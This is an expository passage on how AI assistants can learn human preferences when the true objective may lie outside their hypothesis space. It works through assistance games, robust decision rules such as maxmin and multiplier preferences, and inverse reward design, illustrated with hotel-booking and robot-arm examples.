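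Letting the space grow as evidence comes in has a similar drawback. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues warned that a robot which keeps recomputing its space may overfit to the latest observations. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that a system whose capacity outgrows the number of corrections it receives can absorb each one as a special case without changing its general policy. Suppose Rob's space has a separate value for every hotel in the city. When Alice refuses three noisy hotels, Rob marks down only those three. Its model now fits all three refusals, but it then books her a fourth noisy hotel.

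An enormous space can also leave out what matters. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created an assistance game in a Minecraft-like world, where a person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see. The game has over $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier games had fewer than 20. The assistant can't list them all, so a neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position. The network also predicts the person's next move, and a search program uses both predictions to plan.

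With a simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced that person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. If a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would often break the rest. So an assistant can act sensibly while uncertain which of a huge number of goals a person has, which many researchers had thought computationally infeasible.

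But each of those goals is an arrangement of blocks, and the reward depends only on how many blocks someone still has to place or break. The $10^{400}$ goals therefore don't include a player's wish to build the roof herself. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses and the participants' task was to build them.

Even with a larger set of goals, the assistant still needed a good model of how people play, with a correct rule linking their goals to their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues found that two models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real people poorly. They chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions.

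### Goals in ordinary language

Language can describe preferences that no designer thought of, such as wanting to build the roof oneself. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define open-universe assistance games. In these games, the human has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation, rather than one fixed $\theta$. The reward is the number of current goals that the robot has satisfied. A shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" when the robot asks.

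Exact inference over such a space is intractable. Ma and colleagues have a language model propose sets of goals, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest, and they do not claim that the result is optimal or converges on the truth. To rank the sets, the language model compares two at a time, and if it judges both unlikely, both receive a loss. Every candidate can therefore score badly, whereas under Bayes' rule the probabilities must add up to one, so some candidate always looks good. When every candidate scores badly, the program can keep talking to the user instead of acting. How well this works depends on the language model's judgment of what is unlikely.

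A test on 30 multiple-choice questions measured the ranking separately. When the 20 candidates included rewordings of the right answer, the pairwise method chose correctly every time. When a language model wrote ten candidates, with no guarantee that the right answer was among them, accuracy fell to 33%. Asking a language model directly for the answer did about as well, at 37%. Although English can express almost any goal, the program can select the right one only if it is among the candidates it generates.

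### Adding "something else" to the list

A designer who can't name every objective could add a candidate, "none of the above". The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis in 1970, while asking how scientists should distribute probability if the true theory may not have occurred to anyone. Including this hypothesis gives the truth a probability above zero, so Bayes' rule no longer excludes it from the start.

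To update on even its first piece of evidence, the robot needs the probability of that evidence under each candidate, and "something else" doesn't determine one. That probability would be an average over objectives nobody has formulated, with weights nobody knows. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that working it out when the candidates are scientific theories would mean predicting the future course of science. He suggested comparing only the theories already available, but if the robot compares only the objectives it already has, its hypothesis space can again exclude the truth.

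The designer can make up a figure, but the result then depends on that figure. Suppose the coffee arm gives candidates A and B 49.5% each and "something else" 1%. The designer stipulates that under "something else", half of all pushes lower the cup. After 50 pushes, 30 of them downward, the probability of "something else" has risen to 58%. If the designer had stipulated 30% instead of half, that probability would have fallen to about one in 4,000.

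The catch-all also doesn't help the robot choose an action. The robot compares actions by their value under each candidate objective, and an unknown objective provides no values. If the designer gives all actions the same value under "something else", the robot ranks them as it would without the catch-all.

Different values can help. The confident Rob thinks Alice errs 2% of the time, so he values booking at 40 and asking at 39.7. Suppose he also allows a 10% chance that the room has a problem he can't represent. If it does, booking it would be worth −45, and Alice would refuse it 98% of the time. Booking is now worth 31.5 and asking 35.6, so Rob asks. Any chance of such a problem above about 0.7% would be enough to make him ask.

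But "something else" is now an ordinary candidate with definite predictions, so evidence can get rid of it. If Alice approves the room, the probability of "something else" falls from 10% to about 0.25%. If Rob carries this figure over to the next room and its other beliefs are the same, it books without asking, although it still knows nothing about noise. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's complaint that a robot will update away any doubt that a designer writes down as a candidate. The designer could exempt the doubt from Bayes' rule, but the robot would then need some other rule for making decisions.

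Sometimes a person names the missing objective, and the robot has to add it to the ones it already considers. Philosophers call this awareness growth. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility is added, the probabilities of the old ones shrink by the same proportion, so the odds between them stay the same. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also object that a new possibility can change how the old ones compare.

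The coffee arm shows how this can happen. It has odds of a million to one that the person wants her cup low rather than high. Then someone teaches it about distance from the body. Pushing the arm outwards also lowers the cup, so she may have been trying to move the cup away from her, and the odds between low and high should fall back towards even. To correct its mistake, the robot has to save its old observations and reinterpret them whenever a feature is added to its list, as the feature-learning robot does with the correction that led it to ask.

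### One behaviour, opposite rewards

People also have biases, so a designer who wants the hypothesis space to include the truth must add more hypotheses about how people choose, as well as about what they want. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that if a robot considers every possible way of choosing, it cannot infer what a person wants, however much behaviour it observes.

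They call a way of choosing a planner. It is a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, a complete account of what the person does in every situation. They suppose that the robot already knows her policy perfectly and has nothing left to observe. Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with

$$p(R) = \pi$$

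The proof takes one line. Let $p$ be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$.

Suppose Alice accepts every quiet room and refuses every noisy one. Here are three of the pairs that fit:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What Rob should book |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Takes the best option | Quiet rooms |
| Noise | Takes the worst option | Noisy rooms |
| Nothing in particular | Behaves this way whatever she wants | Anything |

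All three pairs predict every choice Alice makes, so a test for misfit finds nothing wrong with any of them, and the odds between them never move from the prior. Asking Alice doesn't help, because all three also predict the same answer. If Rob gives the first two pairs equal probability, and the stakes are the same under both, then booking a quiet room, booking a noisy one and asking her all have an expected value of zero for Rob. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from earlier work on corrupted rewards, that for any policy a robot in this position follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

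Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, is a natural way to try to rule out the second and third explanations, but it hardly distinguishes what Alice wants from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair $(p, R)$ as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner $p$ has a reversed planner $-p$, defined by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The pair $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, and its program needs little more than two extra minus signs.

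The explanation on which she wants nothing may even be simpler than the truth. A program for any planner-reward pair that fits her behavior becomes a program for her policy once the planner is applied to the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The "wants nothing" pair is close to this minimum because it contains almost nothing besides the policy. The true pair would also have to separate her wants from her biases, including, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If such details took only 100 extra bits, and the prior halved with every bit, the prior would favor the "wants nothing" pair over the true one by about $10^{30}$ to one. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve this problem.

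Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly pairs are close to the minimum length, given a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. They only conjecture that the true pair is much longer, citing how much people's judgements of rationality vary with culture and even with the order of questions. I think the opposite is quite possible, because the shortest description of what Alice does may well include what she wants and how she plans. But even then, the true pair would only come close to tying with the silly ones, and the choice of programming language could decide which is shortest.

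Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A designer can build in such assumptions. With $\beta$ at zero or above, for example, the noisily rational model assumes that nobody reliably picks the worst option. But that model can't represent systematic biases, so Armstrong and Mindermann hope for something between it and no assumptions at all. Any assumption strong enough to make the evidence decisive also excludes some planners, though, and the person's real one may be among them.

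Their other suggestion is to look at how a person reaches her choice. Suppose a poker player holds a full house, which only one pair of cards could beat, but her opponent has been betting very confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and has concluded from his manner that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. If she were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from his behaviour, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. For a human brain, someone would first have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

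### Preferences that no single utility function describes

Every candidate so far gives each outcome a single number, so none can represent someone who finds two options incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if such a person has to choose anyway, she looks error-prone to the robot even when she is fully rational.

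In their model she has two utility functions, say one for time with her family and one for her work. If an option is better on both, she always takes it. If they conflict and she must answer, she combines them with weights $w$ and $1-w$, and $w$ varies a little from one occasion to the next. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the advantages of option $x$ over option $y$ on the two scales, $t$ the average weight and $\tau$ its spread. Then

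$$P(x \text{ over } y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. This looks like an ordinary model of human error, except that the apparent error grows as the two scales pull apart.

Let $t$ be 0.5 and $\tau$ be 0.1. She always chooses a trip that is half a unit better for both her family and her work. She chooses a trip that is 4 units better for her family and 3 worse for her work only 76% of the time, though its average advantage is the same. A robot with a single utility function will conclude that she gets such choices wrong 24% of the time. That is far above the 1.2% at which the confident Rob stops asking, and a robot that is certain of her utility won't defer to her at all. Adding more candidate utility functions doesn't help, because each still ranks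 every pair of options. Most of the comparisons used to train chatbots have the same flaw, since raters usually have to pick one of two answers.

Benavoli and colleagues let the human answer that she can't compare the options, and have the robot learn several utility functions that hold at once. The robot then prefers one action to another only if it is better by all of them, or by a similar test. If she is otherwise rational, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning that no other action beats it in this sense. This guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's, because the robot may find acting and deferring incomparable. In such cases, Benavoli and colleagues have it take no action. They also expect it to defer more often, since several utility functions are harder to learn than one. If she makes errors and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring is always dominated.

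*The Specification Trap* objects that methods of this kind only postpone the problem, because the robot must eventually do one thing. It can apply some hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask the person every time, which isn't practical on a large scale. A deferential robot should ask, but the person then has to approve or veto a proposal that she can't compare with the alternative. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she keeps things as they are unless the proposal is better. This assumption is reasonable for a hotel booking, but less reasonable when she is deciding whether to leave a country before the border closes.

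Several utility functions together can represent incomparable options, so incomparability alone doesn't put the truth beyond every set of utility functions. Changing preferences are harder to capture. *The Specification Trap* describes an assistant that always obtains explicit approval before it acts. After long use, people trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused, and it becomes unclear whether their approval still counts as consent. The designers couldn't have included the answer in the hypothesis space, because the question arose only once people were using the assistant. An open-universe game leaves room to add such a goal later, but the people who would have to notice that it is missing have come to trust the assistant.

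## Decision rules for models that one does not trust

A robot that can't list every possible objective can still change how it makes decisions. Economists, statisticians and control engineers have designed rules for agents that treat their own models as wrong, and most of these rules have the agent prepare for something worse than it expects. These agents usually know what they want but not what will happen, whereas in preference learning the agent doesn't know how much an action is worth to the human. Its model is a probability distribution over that value, such as Rob's belief that Alice could value a hotel booking at anything from −40 to 60.

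### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, the agent has a single probability distribution and doesn't know which outcome will occur. Under ambiguity, it has several distributions and trusts that one of them is right, but doesn't know which. Under misspecification, the right distribution may not be among those the agent considers.

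Suppose Rob knows that 60% of travellers like Alice enjoy a certain hotel. Rob then faces risk about whether she will enjoy it. If instead one survey puts the figure at 40% and another at 80%, and Rob is sure that one of them is right, Rob faces ambiguity. If both surveys covered only price and distance, and Alice cares about street noise, both may be wrong about her.

The standard example of ambiguity comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, list four bets on its colour:

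| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No assignment of probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 implies that red is more probable than black. Bets 3 and 4 add the same prize for yellow to bets 1 and 2, so preferring bet 4 to bet 3 implies that black is more probable than red. Both preferred bets have a known chance of winning, one third for bet 1 and two thirds for bet 4.

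Ellsberg argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly, even though they break the axioms behind expected utility. An agent that follows those axioms has to give black some probability. With no reason to favour black over yellow, it would settle on one third and be indifferent between bets 1 and 2. It would then treat a guess the same way as a count of the balls.

Even so, the urn is an easy case, because the number of black balls is between 0 and 60 and a person who considers all 61 possibilities can be sure that the truth is among them. Formenti points out that people making serious decisions about war, health or the economy can seldom be sure of this.

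### The maxmin rule

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an axiomatic basis for the best-known response to ambiguity in 1989. The agent has an uncertainty set $C$ of probability distributions, and it values an action by its expected utility under the least favourable one:

$$V(a) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(a)]$$

It then chooses the action with the highest such value. For the urn, let $C$ contain every distribution that fits the description, so the probability of black can be anything from 0 to two thirds. Bet 1 is worth $33.33 and bet 2 is worth nothing, because there may be no black balls. Bet 3 is also worth $33.33, because there may be no yellow ones, and bet 4 is worth $66.67. The rule therefore chooses bet 1 over bet 2 and bet 4 over bet 3, as most people do.

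Suppose Rob is unsure which of three beliefs about Alice is right. Under the first, she could value the booking at anything from −40 to 60, with an average of 10. Under the second, the range is −10 to 90, with an average of 40, and under the third it is −60 to 40, with an average of −10. The maxmin rule values the booking at the lowest of these averages, −10, so Rob does nothing. Rob would do nothing even if it found the third belief far-fetched, because the rule doesn't weight beliefs by plausibility. If the designer left out the third belief, the rule would value the booking at 10 and Rob would make it. As Formenti notes, the rule treats all the distributions in the set equally and ignores all the others, so the decision depends heavily on which ones the designer includes.

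An older version, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, considers the worst possible outcome instead of the worst expected value. Rob would then value the booking at −40 even if Rob had reports from a thousand satisfied guests. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, object that this rule is extremely pessimistic in every situation, whatever the evidence.

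### The multiplier rule

Control engineers try to keep a system such as an aircraft stable although they can't model every disturbance. In robust control, they plan as if an adversary were choosing the disturbances. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this idea into economics around 2001. Their agent has one reference model $q$, which it finds useful but doesn't trust. It imagines an adversary who can replace $q$ with any other distribution $p$, but who pays more the further $p$ is from $q$:

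$$V_\lambda(a) = \min_{p} \left\{ E_p[u(a)] + \lambda\, D(p \,\|\, q) \right\}$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence and $\lambda$ is the price of each unit of it. A high price means that the agent largely trusts its model, while a low price lets the adversary stray far from it. The minimum has a simple form:

$$V_\lambda(a) = -\lambda \ln E_q\!\left[e^{-u(a)/\lambda}\right]$$

The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{-u/\lambda}$ and rescales, which makes bad outcomes more probable and good ones less so.

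In the first hotel example, Rob treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely. With $\lambda = 20$,

$$E_q\!\left[e^{-U/20}\right] = \frac{1}{100}\int_{-40}^{60} e^{-u/20}\,du = 0.2\,(e^{2} - e^{-3}) \approx 1.468$$

and $-20 \ln 1.468$ is about −7.7. Booking was worth 10 when Rob trusted its belief, and it is now worse than doing nothing. In the adversary's distribution, the chance that Alice would like the hotel is 13% instead of 60%, and the average value of the booking is −20.7. This distribution has a divergence of 0.65 from Rob's belief, so the adversary pays 20 × 0.65 = 13.0, which brings the total to −7.7.

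| $\lambda$ | Value of booking |
|---|---|
| No distrust (infinite) | 10 |
| 100 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 0.1 |
| 20 | −7.7 |
| 5 | −25.0 |
| Approaching 0 | −40 |

Rob stops booking when $\lambda$ falls just below 40. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the rule turns into Wald's.

A designer could cap the adversary's KL divergence instead of penalizing it. Watson and Holmes show that the worst case has the same form, and that each cap corresponds to some penalty weight $\lambda$. A cap of 0.65 would lead to the same distribution as $\lambda = 20$, but the booking would be worth −20.7, because divergence within the cap carries no penalty.

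Ranking actions by $V_\lambda$ gives the same order as ranking them by the expected value of $-e^{-u/\lambda}$ under $q$, so an agent that distrusts a single model chooses as if it trusted the model but disliked risk. If its reference model for the urn gives each colour a probability of one third, and it distrusts all three probabilities equally, it is indifferent between bets 1 and 2. It needs more than one model to capture ambiguity as well.

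### Distrusting a whole set of models

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine the two rules. Their agent has a set $Q$ of what they call structured models, which it can defend on substantive grounds, as a government might defend the climate models it uses. It fears that none of them is right. It therefore also considers unstructured models, meaning all the other distributions, which have no theory behind them and serve only to test how badly a decision could turn out. The further an unstructured model is from the nearest structured one, the less it counts:

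$$V(a) = \min_{p}\left\{E_p[u(a)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} D(p \,\|\, q)\right\} = \min_{q \in Q}\left\{-\lambda \ln E_q\!\left[e^{-u(a)/\lambda}\right]\right\}$$

The agent applies the multiplier rule to each structured model and takes the lowest result. This reduces to the multiplier rule when there is only one structured model, and to the maxmin rule over $Q$ when $\lambda$ is infinite.

Suppose Rob has two structured models: its original belief, in which the value of booking ranges from −40 to 60, and its confident one, in which it ranges from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 10 on average under the first and 40 under the second, so the maxmin rule gives 10 and Rob books. With $\lambda = 20$, the two values fall to −7.7 and 22.3, and Rob doesn't book because the lower one is negative. Both structured models favour booking, so Rob refrains only because it allows for the possibility that both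 are wrong.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive their criterion from axioms about two rankings of actions. The first contains only comparisons that the agent could justify to others. It ranks action A above action B if A does at least as well under every structured model, after allowing for distrust, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranking describes what the agent does and must cover every pair, because the agent has to choose something.

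Two axioms, consistency and caution, connect the rankings. Under consistency, the agent follows any comparison it can justify. Under caution, it takes a certain outcome over an uncertain action unless it can justify the action as at least as good. In the example, Rob can justify booking under the confident belief but not under the original one, so under caution it does nothing. The minimum over $Q$ comes from caution. Without this axiom, an agent could combine the models less conservatively, for instance by averaging their distrust-adjusted values.

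The criterion also gives up part of a standard axiom called independence. The axiom implies that if Rob refuses a booking, it should also refuse a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of that booking and otherwise nothing. But with the original belief and $\lambda = 20$, Rob values the booking at −7.7 and the lottery at about 0.8, provided it trusts the lottery's odds. The lottery cuts the stakes to a tenth while the penalty for departing from the model stays the same, so the adversary gains less from a large distortion.

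Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that such reversals are hard to avoid. If the agent in their framework satisfies a version of independence that forbids them, it follows the maxmin rule over its structured models. It is then cautious about which of its models is right but ignores the possibility that all of them are wrong. For a designer, the result means that $\lambda$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward without doubling $\lambda$ makes the robot more distrustful.

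An agent that thinks all its models are wrong also has to explain what its probabilities mean, since it can't believe that one of the models is 70% likely to be true. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading the 70% as the probability that the model is the best approximation to the truth, and they assume that there is a single best one. In preference learning, however, the best-fitting model can depend on what the robot does, as it did for the robot arm whose movements changed how a person pushed it.

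### When distrust depends on the evidence

So far $\lambda$ is a fixed number that someone chooses in advance. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), the agent distrusts its models more when they explain its experience badly. After $t$ observations, it compares its best structured model with the best model in a much broader collection of alternatives. Let $L_t$ be the natural log of the ratio between the probabilities that these two models give the whole record, with the broader collection's model on top. The agent then sets

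$$\frac{1}{\lambda_t} = \frac{L_t}{c\,t}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant, and a smaller $c$ makes the agent more sensitive to a poor fit.

For the coffee-carrying arm, the best candidate predicted that 80% of a person's pushes would lower the cup, but only 30 out of 50 did. A model that predicted 60% would have made that result about 187 times as probable, so $L_t$ is 5.2, or 0.105 per push. More pushes in the same proportions leave the figure per push unchanged, so the robot's distrust of the whole list no longer fades, even though its probability for the best candidate still rises towards certainty.

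Bobu and colleagues' robot interpreted a similar signal as a reason to doubt the human. Here the robot treats the poor fit as evidence against its own models, which is safer when it has to decide whether to obey.

Lanzani justifies the formula with two requirements. In the long run, the agent's average payoff should be at most slightly below what it could have guaranteed itself whatever happened. And if its models are nearly right, distrust should barely reduce its payoff, beyond the ordinary risk of never trying a better action. For any tolerance and any decision problem, some value of $c$ meets both requirements. In some problems, rules that always react much more slowly or much more quickly fail one of them. An agent that maximises expected utility can fall short of the guaranteed payoff, and one that always follows the maxmin rule can lose too much when its models are nearly right.

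Suppose the agent eventually settles on one action, and none of its models predicts the results of that action exactly. Lanzani proves that its long-run behaviour then depends on how it reacts to the misfit:

| Reaction to persistent misfit | Rule the agent ends up following |
|---|---|
| Too lenient, so that distrust fades | Expected utility under the best-fitting models |
| In proportion to the average misfit, as in the formula | Robust control, with more distrust the worse the best fit is |
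| Too demanding, so that distrust keeps growing | Maxmin over everything the models don't rule out |

The lenient agent settles into a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as did the robot arm that was sure of a preference nobody had. The demanding agent mistakes ordinary bad luck for a sign that its models have failed. People often make a similar mistake when they expect a short run of results to match the long-run average.

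Whether distrust improves decisions depends on the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a worker faces a tax rate that rises with income but believes it is flat. She mistakes her average rate for the rate on her next dollar, so she works more than she should. When her tax bills surprise her, distrust makes her work less, because a larger income exposes her more to a tax system she doesn't understand. Lanzani cites a study in which about 40% of people had beliefs that matched this mistake, but fewer acted on them. In another example, distrust makes the decision worse. A buyer doesn't realise that sellers who ask for more tend to have better goods, so she bids too little. Distrust pushes her bids further towards zero, because a bid of zero carries no risk of loss, even though it also buys nothing.

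The agent may also never settle on one policy. Lanzani describes a central bank that chooses between a conservative policy and an aggressive one, using models that leave out the fact that the aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under the conservative policy, the models predict well, so the bank comes to trust them and switches to the aggressive policy. Inflation then varies more than the models predict, so the bank trusts them less and becomes conservative again. The bank learns nothing that would end the cycle, because none of its models includes the added variability.

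A robot could go through the same cycle. Rob might book only quiet suburban hotels for a while, see Alice accept them all, and regain enough trust in its models to book her a room on a busy street. Her refusal would make it cautious again, but only until the next run of successes. A designer who watched Rob only during a cautious period would see no sign that it would later make such a risky booking.

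Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, found one way to stop such cycles. Their agent prefers its worst-case scenarios to be simple, meaning that they concentrate probability on few outcomes. When the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one, a strong enough preference for simplicity makes it settle on one of them. The preference tends to favour the safe action, but the agent's set of models still excludes the true one.

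### What no amount of distrust can reach

In all the rules based on KL divergence, the adversary reweights outcomes by multiplying their probabilities under the reference model, so an outcome with probability zero stays at zero, just as a missing candidate does under Bayes' rule. The divergence depends on the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, so it is infinite if the adversary's distribution $p$ gives any probability to an outcome that the reference model $q$ rules out, and any positive penalty on divergence, however small, keeps the adversary from choosing such a distribution.

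Suppose that every candidate on Rob's list values an action somewhere between 5 and 20. Any distribution $p$ that the adversary can afford then lies entirely within that range, so $E_p[u] \ge 5$. The price is never negative, so

$$V_\lambda(a) \ge 5 \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0$$

If Rob considers all values from 5 to 20 equally likely, the action's average value is 12.5. The multiplier rule gives 12.0 with $\lambda = 20$, 7.7 with $\lambda = 1$ and 5.5 with $\lambda = 0.1$. However little Rob trusts its belief, it never considers the action harmful. Using several structured models doesn't help if all of them exclude values below 5, because the adversary has to start from one of them.

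Carey's robot with the sign error is a case of this kind. It thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 and the safe one is worth 1. Any of these KL-based rules can lower its estimate of the risky action's value, but not below 2, so it still takes the risky action.

In the framework of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the limit comes from a single axiom, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two actions that have the same results with probability one under every structured model. If two rooms differ only in street noise, and every structured model gives probability one to Alice not minding noise, Rob must find the rooms equally good. The paper notes that without this axiom, the agent could use a measure of distance that assigns a finite penalty to outcomes its models exclude.

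Lanzani's results are limited in the same way. As distrust grows without limit, the value that the agent assigns to an action approaches the payoff of the worst outcome its models allow. Lanzani assumes that the models give positive probability to everything that can happen, so this worst-case payoff doesn't protect an agent whose models exclude the real danger. Lanzani's agent also knows how much each observed outcome is worth to it, whereas a robot that observes approvals and pushes has to infer their worth from the candidates it is supposed to distrust.

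A further obstacle arises when each candidate objective counts as a separate model. Lanzani's rule applies distrust within each model and then takes an ordinary average across them. If a candidate gives an action one definite value, the adversary has nothing to reweight within that model. Suppose carrying the cup low is worth 1 under candidate A and −1 under candidate B, and A is a million times as likely as B. The rule then values carrying the cup low at almost exactly 1, whatever the level of distrust.

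The designer could treat the robot's whole belief as one reference model, so that the adversary can shift probability from A to B. Carrying the cup low then looks worse than doing nothing if $1/\lambda$ is above 13.8, the natural log of a million. But each further push adds 0.277 on average to the log of the odds, while the misfit per push stays at 0.105, so the robot's confidence in A keeps growing with the evidence after its distrust has settled, at about 21 with $c = 0.005$. After about 75 pushes, the robot is sure enough of A to carry the cup low anyway.

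Giving every bad outcome a tiny positive probability would remove the zero, and the multiplier rule can magnify small probabilities enormously. Suppose Rob adds a one-in-a-million chance that the action worth 5 to 20 is really worth −45. The rule then rates the action as harmful once $\lambda$ falls below about 3.3. At that $\lambda$, though, Rob would value the original hotel booking at about −29 instead of 10, so it would also turn down many ordinary bookings. The designer would still have to think of the bad outcome and keep later evidence from lowering its probability further.

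### Wider uncertainty sets and who chooses their size

Other uncertainty sets can include outcomes that the reference model excludes. One kind, which Watson and Holmes describe, mixes the model with something else. The agent trusts its reference model with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and allows any distribution from some outside class with probability $\varepsilon$. If the worst outcome in that class is a loss of $K$, the action that Rob values at 12.5 becomes worth

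$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 12.5 - \varepsilon K$$

With a possible loss of 45, the action looks harmful once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 22%. With a possible loss of 1,000, an $\varepsilon$ of 1.3% is enough. If the loss has no limit, the action looks harmful for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, and so does every other action to which the mixture applies. Statisticians therefore usually restrict the outside class.

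A second kind of set is defined by how far probability moves instead of how much it changes. Under the Wasserstein distance, shifting a possible value from 5 to −5 counts the same as shifting it from 20 to 10, whether or not the model allowed for −5. If the adversary may move values by up to 13 units on average, it can lower the value of Rob's action from 12.5 to −0.5. The designer can also let the adversary alter the reward directly, by up to 13 units for each action. The result is the same for a single decision, but in longer tasks the robot needs an algorithm that plans against such changes.

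A robot can still choose badly with a wider set. Suppose the designer of Carey's faulty robot lets the adversary subtract up to 10 from the value of any action except switching off, which stays at 0. The risky action, which the robot values at 28 on average, falls to 18, and the safe one falls from 1 to −9. The robot now prefers switching off to the safe action, but it still chooses the risky one. If the designer knew which action was safe and exempted it, the robot would choose that action once the adversary could subtract more than 27 from the risky one. The designer must therefore decide which values the robot may trust, as well as how wide to make the set.

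When models make testable predictions, data can help in choosing $\lambda$. Some economists set it so that the agent guards against only those distributions it would have trouble telling apart from its reference model. In the hotel example with $\lambda = 20$, the adversary's distribution has a divergence of 0.65 from Rob's belief. If that distribution were correct, and Rob could observe what each booking was worth, ten bookings would typically give odds of several hundred to one in its favour. With a long record of successful bookings, Rob could rule that distribution out and use a higher $\lambda$.

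But Rob doesn't observe what bookings are worth, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can fit opposite objectives equally well. If the uncertainty set included every objective that Alice's behaviour couldn't rule out, it would contain the reverse of each one. Any action with a positive value under one objective would have a negative value under its reverse, so no action could beat doing nothing. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) describe the general dilemma in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*. If people knew exactly how a model was wrong, they would repair it, but if they allow for too many possible errors, they can say little that helps with the decision. A robot's designer has to choose a set of objectives between these extremes, which requires some idea of how large the errors in the robot's candidates could be.

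## Planning against the worst candidate objective

A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, but the robot may later meet others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore has the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definitive statement of it. The robot works out what else she might have meant, then looks for a plan that does well under the worst of those possibilities.

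### The lava example

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She considers only dirt and grass, and she writes a reward function that works well on maps with those two terrains. Later the robot encounters lava. Her reward function doesn't give lava a meaningful score, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the situations they considered. If $\tilde r$ is the reward function she wrote and $r$ is what she really wants, then

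$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, E[r(\xi) \mid \tilde r]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the route that a robot following $\tilde r$ would take on the original maps, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate $r$. The exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every other reward function she could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One approximation treats $\tilde r$ as equivalent to $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces on the original maps.

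Those maps contain no lava, so they provide no evidence about its value. Suppose three candidate objectives assign the same rewards to dirt, grass and the target, but assign −10, 0 and 10 to a square of lava. All three would have led to the same behaviour on the original maps, so they remain equally probable. Crossing one square of lava would save time worth 3. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses it. In the worst case crossing loses 7, so the cautious robot goes around.

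Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps that were 5% lava, and counted how often the robot entered a lava square. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, the cautious version reliably stayed out. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed now gave different readings for some squares, with one indicating the target and the other grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected, whereas a robot that followed the written reward would head for the ambiguous squares if they were close.

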